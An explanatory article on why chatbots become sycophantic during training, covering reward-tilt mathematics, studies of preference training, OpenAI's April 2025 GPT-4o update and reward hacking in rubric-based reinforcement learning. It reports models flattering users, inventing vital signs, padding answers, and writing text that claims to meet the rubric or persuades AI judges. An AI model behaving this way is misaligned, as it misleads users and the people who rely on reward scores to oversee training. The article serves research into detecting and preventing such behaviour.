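Suppose every answer that agrees with the muscle myth scores 0.5, every correction scores 0, and $\beta$ is 2. The agreeing answers have a weight of $e^{1} = 2.72$, and the corrections have a weight of 1. The numerator is $0.3 \times 0.7 \times 1.72 = 0.36$, and $Z$ is $0.3 \times 2.72 + 0.7 = 1.52$. Dividing gives an increase of 0.24, so agreement rises from 30% to about 54%. If the agreeing answers scored 0.5 lower than the corrections, agreement would fall to about 14%.

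When training is weak, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, and the change is approximately

$$\beta\, p(1-p)\,(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0),$$

where $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ are the average rewards for agreeing and correcting. The direction then depends only on which average is higher. A positive difference is a reward tilt. In the example, this approximation gives an increase of 21 points, not far from the exact 24.

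The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the chatbot agrees half the time and close to zero when it almost never agrees. If only 1% of the original answers confirmed the myth, the same reward at $\beta = 2$ would raise agreement to 2.7%. Shapira and colleagues infer that a tilted reward has little effect on a chatbot with firm knowledge. This holds for moderate training, but at $\beta = 10$ the same gap of 0.5 would raise agreement from 1% to 60%. Only a policy that never agrees is completely safe, because training multiplies the original probability of agreement, and a probability of zero stays at zero.

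Averages can also mislead when training is strong, because the exponential gives enormous weight to a few very high scores. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 1% are charming enough to score 5. Agreeing answers average 0.05, so there is no reward tilt, and training at $\beta = 0.5$ lowers agreement from 30% to 22%. Training at $\beta = 2$ instead raises agreement to 93%, nearly all of it from the charming answers. Similarly, a few very high-scoring corrections can outweigh a tilt towards agreement.

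Best-of-N selection behaves differently because it uses only the order of the scores. It changes the rate of agreement by $N \operatorname{Cov}(A, U^{N-1})$, where $U$ is the share of the original policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. If every agreeing answer beat every correction by any margin, choosing the best of four samples would raise agreement from 30% to 76%, since one agreeing sample would be enough. The charming answer has far less effect here because it makes up only 0.3% of the samples. Choosing the best of 16 would return it about 5% of the time, however high its score.

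### From raters' choices to a reward tilt

To explain where a tilt comes from, Shapira and colleagues compare each agreeing answer $y_1$ with each correction $y_0$ and average the log-odds of the raters' choices:

$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{P(y_0 \succ y_1)}\right].$$

If raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry rule and the reward model fits them perfectly, $B$ equals the difference in average reward between agreeing and correcting. If raters choose agreement 62% of the time in every such pair, $B$ is 0.5, as in the muscle example. A fairly mild preference among raters can therefore nearly double the chatbot's agreement at $\beta = 2$.

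However, counting how often agreement wins can give the wrong answer. Suppose nine agreeing answers each beat the corrections 60% of the time, while a tenth, which is grossly flattering, wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average reward is 0.09 lower than that of the corrections because a 1% win rate implies a very low score for the tenth answer.

Real choices may not follow the Bradley-Terry rule. In the mixed pool of raters described earlier, adding a rude falsehood to the data changed the order of the other two answers. In such cases, $B$ can be positive while the fitted reward favours correction. Shapira and colleagues give an artificial example with four answers, but they prove that a large enough bias towards agreement always produces a tilt. The size needed depends on how badly the model fits comparisons between agreeing answers and corrections.

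They suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. The agreeing answer may seem more supportive, even to a rater who knows better, or the rater may hold the same false belief as the user. They conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person is certain to hold the belief.

### Reward tilt in three reward models

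Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement with the user, using questions from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and similar sets. In some prompts the user suggests an answer, as in "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure", and in others the user objects to the chatbot's previous answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128 answers. The three were DeBERTa-v3, Beaver-7B and a model based on OpenLLaMA.

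The agreeing answers had a higher average reward than the correcting answers on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, so greater size did not help within this range. It was slightly higher when the user challenged a previous answer.

The instruction to support the user probably made the answers more encouraging as well as changing their position, and the experiment did not control for tone or length. One of the listed prompt templates also has the user suggest the correct answer, in which case a higher reward for agreement would be appropriate. If the reported share includes those prompts, it may overstate how often the reward favours a false belief.

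Shapira and colleagues then sampled answers from a different language model and used a reward model to pick the best of N. As N grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on prompts with a tilt and less sycophantic on the others. Some pattern like this was expected, because the same reward model was used to measure the tilt and choose the answers. But the tilt measured on one language model's answers also predicted how sycophancy would change in another's, which is more informative.

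They also found that a publicly available chatbot was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning with PPO, a widely used training algorithm, than before it. A single chatbot is weak evidence, since its training may have changed its behaviour in ways unrelated to the measured tilt.

### How much is there before preference training?

If preference training were the main source of sycophancy, chatbots should become much more sycophantic during it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tests this in three model families whose developers released a copy from each training stage: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion).

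They used three benchmarks. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer about mathematics or medicine when the user objects. A benchmark by Perez and colleagues measures agreement with users' opinions on philosophy, politics and language research. The third is ELEPHANT, the test of social sycophancy mentioned earlier. The table gives the change during preference training, in percentage points.

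| Benchmark | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers (SycEval) | −5.4 | +3.3 | −5.8 |
| Agreeing with opinions (Perez) | 0.0 | +2.2 | +7.2 |
| Social sycophancy (ELEPHANT) | −2.4 | +4.0 | −0.8 |

Sycophancy rose in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four. Across all nine, it rose by an average of only 0.3 points. After supervised fine-tuning but before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training.

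Only the first row concerns false claims. A model can agree with an opinion without making an error, and ELEPHANT's validation score counts sympathy as sycophancy. On SycEval, preference training made two of the three models more resistant to mistaken objections. The base models, which had learned only to continue text, gave in most often, at rates between 59% and 78%. After supervised fine-tuning, all three families gave in less often than their base models, at rates between 51% and 61%, but fine-tuning did not always cause the drop. SmolLM3's rate had already fallen to 24.5% during an intermediate stage of training, and supervised fine-tuning raised it to 53.4%.

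For OLMo 3, the largest late increase came after preference training, during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. This stage raised its agreement with opinions by 11.7 points and its rate of abandoning correct answers by 4.1 points. So rewarding correct answers doesn't necessarily make a chatbot more likely to stand by them when a user objects.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of the behaviour in the training data. They found a direction in each model's activations that separates agreeing with a user's opinion from disagreeing, and measured how strongly samples of the training data activated it. Average activation was similar for supervised fine-tuning and preference training examples, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many supervised fine-tuning examples. In all three families, the four datasets with the highest averages came from supervised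 fine-tuning, and many high-average datasets involved personas.

This evidence is suggestive at best. The direction comes from opinion questions, so it may not capture agreement with false claims. The number of examples in each stage is also a poor guide to their effect, because supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate an answer, while preference training teaches it to favour one answer over another. In all three families, the preferred answers activated the direction more strongly than the rejected ones, so the preference data did lean towards agreement by this measure.

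### Where the two studies conflict

The theorem and the study of training stages are compatible. The theorem gives the effect of training on a particular reward, not how sycophantic the policy was to begin with. It also allows average agreement to fall. Suppose 35% of prompts have a gap of 0.5 in favour of agreement and 65% have a gap of 0.5 in favour of correction. With 30% agreement at the start and $\beta = 2$, agreement rises to 54% on the first group and falls to 14% on the second, for an average of 28%. A benchmark reporting only the average would show a small improvement, even though training had made the chatbot much worse on about a third of the prompts.

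Studies disagree about how much of the sycophancy in finished chatbots comes from preference training. Shapira and colleagues start from the observation that sycophancy often increases at this stage. Yang and colleagues examined three model families and found that it increased less than half the time, and by modest amounts. Their evidence covers more models and stages than the single PPO comparison, so it is evidence against preference training being the usual main cause, at least in small open models.

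This evidence doesn't settle the question for the largest commercial chatbots. Yang and colleagues point out that larger models may behave differently, and that frontier models wrote a sizable part of the data for supervised fine-tuning. Those frontier models had already gone through preference training, so a small model could learn to be agreeable by imitating them before its own preference training began. The three families also used preference methods such as direct preference optimization, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Under ideal conditions this gives the same trained policy as the formula with $e^{\beta r}$, but neither study shows how closely the two match in practice.

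A stricter test would combine the two approaches. Researchers could measure the tilt on each prompt with a reward model fitted to the developer's own preference data, then compare the same chatbot's answers to that prompt before and after preference training.

### Giving way because of uncertainty

A chatbot that drops its answer when a user objects may be flattering the user, or it may already have been uncertain. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tried to distinguish these two explanations. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, on multiple-choice questions about medicine, economics and business, asking each question 50 or 100 times to measure the model's uncertainty. They counted a model as certain of an answer only if it gave that answer every time.

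In a separate conversation, the model chose among four options, and the user then proposed a fifth, which was always wrong. The table shows how often the seven models switched to it on average.

| Questions | All | Certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 31.3% | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 26.6% | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 12.6% | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 19.2% | 16.2% | 29.9% |

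Models switched to the user's wrong suggestion more often when they were uncertain, by 10.6 to 27.5 percentage points depending on the subject. The difference was largest for Llama 3.3 70B on economics, which switched 7.0% of the time when certain and 77.2% when uncertain. Across models, switching became more common in both cases when the wrong suggestion was more plausible or the user seemed more expert.

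But uncertainty accounts for only a small part of the switching. Leaving out every uncertain question lowers the average switching rate by 2 to 3 percentage points, because the models were certain about most questions and often switched on those too. Qwen 2.5 32B switched on 48.9% of the diagnosis questions it had been certain about.

Guo and colleagues attribute switching under certainty to sycophancy from preference training, and other switching to gaps in knowledge. Their experiment doesn't establish either cause, because it included only finished chatbots. The high SycEval rates of the base models suggest that models can give in without preference training. Conversely, a reward tilt may have much of its effect on questions where a model is unsure. Its rate of agreement, $p$, is probably well away from zero on those questions, where $p(1-p)$ is large and the same tilt changes its behaviour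 more. Uncertainty and a reward tilt can therefore contribute to the same mistake.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a reward making a chatbot more agreeable is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, released on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By 27 April, the company had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

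OpenAI trains its chatbots on a weighted combination of reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the user feedback probably amplified the shift. It also suspects that the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations can worsen sycophancy in some cases.

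As in the coughing example, changing the weights can reverse which answer has the higher weighted sum, even if each signal's scores stay the same. OpenAI has not published its real weights.

Thumbs ratings also fit the conjecture about people who rate answers to their own prompts. If a user tells ChatGPT that muscle turns into fat and it corrects him, he decides whether the correction deserves a thumbs-down, and no independent rater sees the exchange.

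OpenAI released the model after its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to a small trial with real users, which had gone well. That trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage figures. A chatbot trained partly to earn users' approval was likely to do well on these measures, so its success was poor evidence that the reward was sound.

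OpenAI had said in a shorter post a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the second post, it promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, add tests for sycophancy and take testers' impressions more seriously.

This account comes from the developer, which called its diagnosis an early assessment. The developer gave no figures for how much sycophancy rose or how much each change contributed, and it described flattery and emotional validation more than agreement with factual errors. The account is still important evidence that changing the rewards can make a widely used chatbot more sycophantic, whatever the chatbot learned at earlier stages.

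### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. They require that training leave the chatbot no more likely to agree than it was before, and they look for the policy that meets this condition while staying as close as possible to the one that ordinary training would produce. There is exactly one, and the penalty that leads to it is

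$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

In the muscle example, a penalty of $\lambda = 0.5$ cancels the advantage of agreeing and brings agreement back down from 54% to 30%. If the reward already favours correction, the penalty is zero. In the example where one answer in a hundred is charming, no penalty is needed at $\beta = 0.5$, but a penalty of 1.7 is needed at $\beta = 2$. A developer who trains harder may therefore need a larger penalty, or need one where none was needed before. Computing a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. It keeps the average rate of agreement from rising, but agreement can still rise on some prompts.

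The penalty prevents agreement with false beliefs from increasing but does not reduce existing agreement. If a chatbot confirmed the muscle myth 30% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, it would still confirm it 30% of the time after training with the penalty. This matters a good deal if Yang and colleagues are right about where sycophancy begins.

A penalty that applies only to false beliefs doesn't affect users who are right, but the developer needs a way to tell which beliefs are false. Suppose a developer who can't do this penalizes all agreement, and a user says, correctly, that muscle can't turn into fat. The chatbot initially agrees 70% of the time. If agreement scores 0.5 higher, ordinary training at $\beta = 2$ would raise this to 86%. A penalty of 0.5 would keep it at 70%, and a larger one would lower it. Fein and colleagues ran into the same problem when they removed agreement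 from reward models' activations.

The method also needs a reliable detector of agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest an AI judge, a small trained classifier or a probe of the model's activations, but they warn that a chatbot may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. An evasive reply such as "people have different views on muscle and fat" could avoid the penalty without correcting the user's belief. They did not test the penalty, but they cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. Nobody has measured whether the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of a chatbot's other qualities than a cruder one.

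### Choosing which answers to check

Another approach is to correct the reward before training on it. An expert might check a few hundred answers, and the developer would use the verdicts to correct the AI judge. The expert usually sees typical answers from the current chatbot. If the judge's errors concern answers that the chatbot rarely gives, the expert will probably never see those answers, but training will make them common.

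Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, propose envelope sampling, a different way to choose the answers. They consider every reward function within a certain distance of the judge's. For each possible answer, they find the highest probability that a policy trained on any of these rewards would give it. They then draw answers for the expert in proportion to these probabilities. In practice, they start from a policy trained on the uncorrected judge and give extra weight to its less likely answers.

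The justification is a bound on how much worse the final policy can be than one trained on the true reward:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\beta}{2}\; C(\rho)\; \operatorname{Var}_{\rho}(h - r).$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of answers shown to the expert, $h$ is the true reward and $r$ is the corrected reward. The variance measures the errors that remain on answers drawn from $\rho$. The factor $C(\rho)$ is the largest ratio between the probability that some trained policy gives an answer and the probability that the expert sees it. If a chatbot could end up giving an answer half the time, but the expert sees it once in a thousand draws, the ratio for that answer is 500. Envelope sampling makes $C(\rho)$ as small as possible.

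Dandapanthula and colleagues tested this on trivia questions in which the user believes a wrong answer. The chatbot, Qwen3.8-27B, could give only the correct answer or the user's, and the judge rewarded agreement. Before training, the chatbot gave the user's wrong answer 3.1% of the time. Training on the uncorrected judge at $\beta = 4$ raised this to 37.7%, so a low initial rate of agreement did not prevent a large increase.

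With 256 labels on the chatbot's own typical answers, the error rate after training was still above 33%, because about 97% of the labels were for correct answers. Using the same number of labels from envelope sampling, which picked the wrong answer half the time, the error rate after training was 2.1%, lower than before training. Labelling both answers to all 58 questions took about 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from the original chatbot.

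The method also worked on a more realistic task, in which a small model wrote medical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded notes that recorded vital signs, so the model could raise its score by inventing them. Before training, 1.6% of notes contained three or more invented vital signs. A stronger model then revised the judge's criteria using eight labelled notes. Later training raised the share to 19.8% when those eight notes were typical ones, but lowered it to 1.0% when envelope sampling supplied them. Another language model provided the labels and the quality ratings, so physicians still need to confirm the result.

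The trivia experiment is a favourable case. The researchers replaced the judge's score with the true one for each labelled answer and tested the chatbot on the same questions, so the corrections did not have to carry over to new ones. The theory also assumes that the true reward is fairly close to the judge's, which a developer usually can't verify. The labels must also be correct, because envelope sampling sends the judge's most dangerous mistakes to an expert, and an expert who shares one of the judge's false beliefs, such as that muscle turns into fat, will confirm it.

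## Does grading against a written rubric protect accuracy?

Instead of correcting an AI judge's scores one answer at a time, a developer can tell the judge in advance what a good answer contains. A rubric is a written list of such criteria, each with a weight. The judge marks every criterion as met or not met, and a formula turns the marks into a single reward. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use

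$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 otherwise. Criteria with negative weights describe faults, and an answer earns their points by avoiding them. The reward runs from 0 to 1.

*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi et al., 2026) gives part of a rubric for a question about how the pH of water depends on temperature. The excerpt awards 10 points for stating that the pH of pure water changes with temperature and isn't always 7, 9 for mentioning that water absorbs heat when it splits into ions, and 4 for noting that a pH value should come with the measurement temperature. On these three criteria, an answer that meets only the first two scores 19 out of 23, or 0.83.

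### From a constitution to a checklist

The approach goes back to Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, in which an AI model gives feedback on answers using a fixed list of written principles. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes how later methods moved from principles that apply to every prompt to criteria specific to each prompt. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations. Training takes far more prompts than that, so developers often have language models write the rubrics.

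Shan and Shao argue for rubrics because people can read and control them. A developer can make accuracy a criterion, choose its weight and look up which answers failed it. The marks for each criterion are therefore readable in a way that a single score isn't, although training still uses only the total.

A rubric can also protect accuracy when the judge doesn't know the subject. In the pH example, the judge only compares the answer with a statement that the rubric's author has already checked, so even a judge with a false belief about chemistry can mark the criterion correctly. But the author has to get the facts right and anticipate the errors that answers will contain.

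### How the sum rewards a dangerous mistake

Suppose a user asks how to treat a minor burn. The rubric has one point for each of nine pieces of advice, such as cooling the burn under running water and taking off any rings, and one point for making no false claims. One answer includes all nine but falsely adds that butter helps the skin heal, so it scores 9 out of 10. Another includes only seven but says nothing false, so it scores 8. Training on this reward pushes the chatbot towards the answer with the false claim.

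Truth would have priority only if the criterion on false claims outweighed all the others combined, which here would take more than nine points. Real rubrics give correctness far less weight than that. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from the rubrics for 500 prompts. Criteria that require the judge to check whether the answer is correct made up 3.6% of the weight, while those that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a clear style, made up 90.2%.

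The first figure includes many criteria that do reward truth. About half of the total weight was for stating a specific fact, and an answer that states it is correct on that point if the rubric's author was right. But these criteria don't check the rest of the answer. The nine correct pieces of advice about burns earn their points even if the answer also recommends butter.

### More complete and less accurate

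Mahmoud and colleagues tested what such rubrics do in training by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. With the rubric, they rated the trained model's answer better on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they rated the original model's answer better on 78.4%.

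Without the rubric, the judges also rated each model's answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

On the judges' scale for factual correctness, a 5 means one or two incorrect claims and a 3 means three or four, so the trained model made roughly one more error per answer. Its answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the criteria for including something tended to make more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of their claims that were false was about the same (−0.01). The model may therefore have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims.

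Mahmoud and colleagues present these correlations as a plausible explanation, not proof of a cause. They trained each configuration only once, and all the judges were language models.

### Do the criteria or the addition cause the damage?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a larger reversal on clinical questions. It measures "coverage" by HealthBench's criteria for each conversation, and "appropriateness" by separate criteria that physicians agreed on and that training never used, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on rubrics raised its coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. In another case, the advice to call 911 came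 after more than 2,000 characters.

Appropriateness differs from accuracy, since an answer can bury urgent advice without saying anything false. On MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, the same training lowered the model's score only from 65.2% to 62.6%, and the score of an 8-billion-parameter version hardly changed. The models had mostly kept their knowledge but gave worse advice.

The researchers detected the incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring how the reward changed. Naming an item from the checklist without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9, and adding an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by 0.3. A harmless paraphrase changed the reward by about one point, so the deletion and the added test had essentially no effect.

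*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the damage to adding up criteria one by one, which lets easy points make up for a missed decision. Its alternative, called ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out an emergency and deciding where the patient should go. A group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

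$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}.$$

Here $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, $W_k$ is their total weight, and $q_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels the group's points if the answer does something such as delaying urgent care. In practice, the judge reads a description of the whole group and gives the group a single verdict.

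Grouping criteria changes how much reward a model gains by improving on one of them. Suppose a group has four equally weighted criteria, and a model meets each of the first three half the time, independently. Improving on the fourth then adds half as much reward as it would under a simple sum, because the model usually misses at least one of the other three and so gets no credit for the group. If the model meets each of the first three 90% of the time, the same improvement adds almost three times as much reward as under a simple sum.

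The researchers compared this method with several others, using the 4-billion-parameter model:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Sum, with shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
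| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

The grouped version and the overall score kept the same wording for the criteria, so the improvement in those rows must come from how the reward combines the criteria. An overall score did as well as ProRubric, so strict groups may matter less than no longer rewarding each criterion separately. Removing the failure clauses lowered ProRubric's appropriateness by 2.3 points, which is within the variation between training runs.

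Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to gaps in the rubrics, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to adding up points. The controlled comparison shows that adding up points is part of the cause. But ProRubric recovered less than two-fifths of the lost appropriateness, so gaps in the rubrics could also be a large part of it. ProRubric also still adds up points across groups, so extra material continues to raise the score, and its answers were about three times as long as the untrained model's.

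The damage also depends on the subject. Under the simple sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in ordinary dialogue (on a smaller set of prompts), but rose by 16.0 in creative and professional writing. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered little of the loss, and only rewritten groups helped noticeably. An AI judge gave all these scores, though the researchers calibrated it against physicians.

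### Judges that credit what isn't there

Gaps in a rubric distort the scores even when the judge applies it perfectly. A weak judge also wrongly credits criteria that the answer doesn't meet. To measure the judge's errors, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three frontier models apply the same rubrics that the judge used in training. They then counted the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit but all three models rejected.

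With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes. They gave credit when an answer met only one part of a multi-part criterion, only implied the required statement, or only mentioned something on the same topic. Such a judge might credit the burn answer for explaining when to see a doctor because it contains the word "doctor".

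The two judges had scored much closer together on ordinary answers. Their verdicts were compared with those of medical experts using macro-F1, which gives passes and fails equal weight. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 out of 100 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2, while the unanimous verdict of the three frontier models scored 80.5. As in the experiment with invented vital signs, a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers therefore poorly predicts how it will perform in training.

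An answer's wording can also influence a judge. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 14 AI judges mathematical solutions with deliberate errors, then added persuasive sentences to the same solutions. Some flattered the judge, and others claimed that an expert had approved the solution. The most effective kind claimed that the solution used reasoning the judge had supported before. Across four of the judges and six sets of problems, these sentences raised the average score in 22 of 24 combinations, by as much as 8%.

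Larger models were not reliably better at resisting persuasion. Averaged over the six sets, the appeal to past judgments raised scores by about 4% for the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 and 2% for the 14-billion-parameter version. Warning the judges about persuasion helped only partly. These judges are now old, and the persuasive sentences typically added only about 0.1 points on a five-point scale. But a small bonus still matters in training, because GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, and 0.1 points can decide between two that are otherwise equal. The judges' starting scores are more worrying, since the two Qwen models gave most sets of flawed solutions around 3.5 out of 5 even without the persuasive sentences.

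*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested AI judges that assess answers about images. With the image, question and answer unchanged, an ordinary plausible explanation shifted their judgements by about as much on average as deliberate persuasion did. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites earlier findings that AI judges prefer eloquent answers to more accurate ones, and that they penalize expressions of uncertainty even though human raters don't. So replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't remove the advantage of a confident style, and may increase it.

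### Answers that vouch for themselves

In an experiment by Wang, Shi and colleagues, a model learned to raise its score by claiming that its answers met the rubric. It first learned to imitate answers from a larger model that had seen the rubrics and been told to maximize the score, and then went through reinforcement learning on science rubrics. When asked for a derivation in statistical physics, the trained model replied that the derivation was complete, that "the argument is factual" and that the response met the rubric's criteria. The judge gave this reply a perfect score. It gave 0.648 to a differently trained model's reply, which contained actual formulas.

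By the 600th training step, an automatic search flagged such language in 75.2% of the first model's answers. Wang, Shi and colleagues then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, instructing it not to give credit for claims of correctness or compliance alone. The model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The judge could evidently distinguish claims from content but didn't do so without the instruction.

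The differently trained model used this language in only 1.7% of its answers, and regrading barely changed its score. Its first stage of training compared its own answers, word by word, with the larger model's predictions instead of training it to imitate complete answers. The other model may therefore have picked up the habit through imitation before reinforcement learning made it common. Taking the instruction to maximize the score out of the larger model's prompt did not solve the problem, because reinforcement learning then produced outlines that earned credit without the required content.

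Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately introduced this fault by adding a fixed bonus to the reward whenever an answer contained self-praise. They also recorded the reward without the bonus. During training, the reward with the bonus kept rising while the reward without it stalled or fell. A Qwen3 model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before any training. After training on health questions, it scored 36.1 when the training reward included the bonus and 47.4 when it didn't.

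They also planted biases towards particular words, formats and blessings. Two of the eight combinations of bias and dataset produced no reward hacking. In the other six, the model began exploiting a bias sooner if the favoured feature had often accompanied good answers early in training. So if confident answers are usually better at first, a judge's bias towards confidence may be among those a model exploits soonest.

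### Which remedies put truth first?

A stronger judge reduces unearned credit. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The results in the earlier table come from a run with the stronger judge, and factual correctness still fell. In the burn example, even a perfect judge would give the butter answer 9 points and the correct one 8.

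Requiring the judge to quote evidence guards against empty claims. In their final evaluations, but not in training, Wang, Shi and colleagues had the judge quote the passage that satisfied each criterion about content, then checked that the passage appeared in the answer. A quotation proves that the answer contains a statement, which is enough if the criterion itself states a checked fact. It doesn't show that the rest of the answer is true, and the judge could find a genuine quotation in the butter answer for all nine pieces of advice.

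In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly leave out some criteria at each training step and score all the answers to a prompt on the rest, so a trick that satisfies one criterion earns points only some of the time. When a stronger judge graded answers to new questions late in training, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with about half the criteria left out scored 57.4% instead of 50.4% on science and 30.1% instead of 28.2% on medicine. The training judge still credited many criteria that the stronger judge rejected, but their share fell from 37% to 30% in science and from 40% to 37% in medicine.

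Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell by 16 points from its peak, compared with 22 points without dropout. Both peaks were close to 70%, so stopping training at the peak would have helped more than dropout did. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to find the peak without a stronger judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. During training, this measure had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 with the frontier models' scores.

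Neither dropout nor early stopping changes the relative importance of truth. Over many training steps, every criterion keeps its share of the weight. If a developer removes five of the burn rubric's ten criteria at random, the butter answer wins in 50% of cases, ties in 36% and loses in 14%.

The ranking does change with a veto, where the reward for the burn question is 0 if the judge finds a false claim and the usual sum otherwise. The table compares this veto with a simple sum and with scoring by group. The groups are cooling (three points), dressing the wound (three points plus the one for no false claims) and getting help (three points).

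| Answer | Sum | Groups | Sum with veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, recommends butter | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Correct, lacks two points about getting help | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Correct, lacks one point each about cooling and getting help | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Complete, recommends butter, judge misses the error | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Grouping the criteria ranks the correct answer first only if its omissions fall in the same group. A veto ranks it first whether or not they do, and so would giving the criterion on false claims more than nine points. But all of these methods fail if the judge misses the error.

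A veto can work with an unreliable judge if the judge's mistakes are random. The butter answer earns 1 when the judge misses the error and 0 when the judge catches it, so its average reward falls below the correct answer's 0.8 once the judge catches the error more than 20% of the time. If the judge also rejects one correct answer in ten, that threshold rises to 28%. Under the simple sum, no detection rate is high enough. However, training favours whatever wording gets an error past the judge, so the detection rate may fall as training goes on. And if the judge itself believes the false claim about butter, it will never veto the answer.

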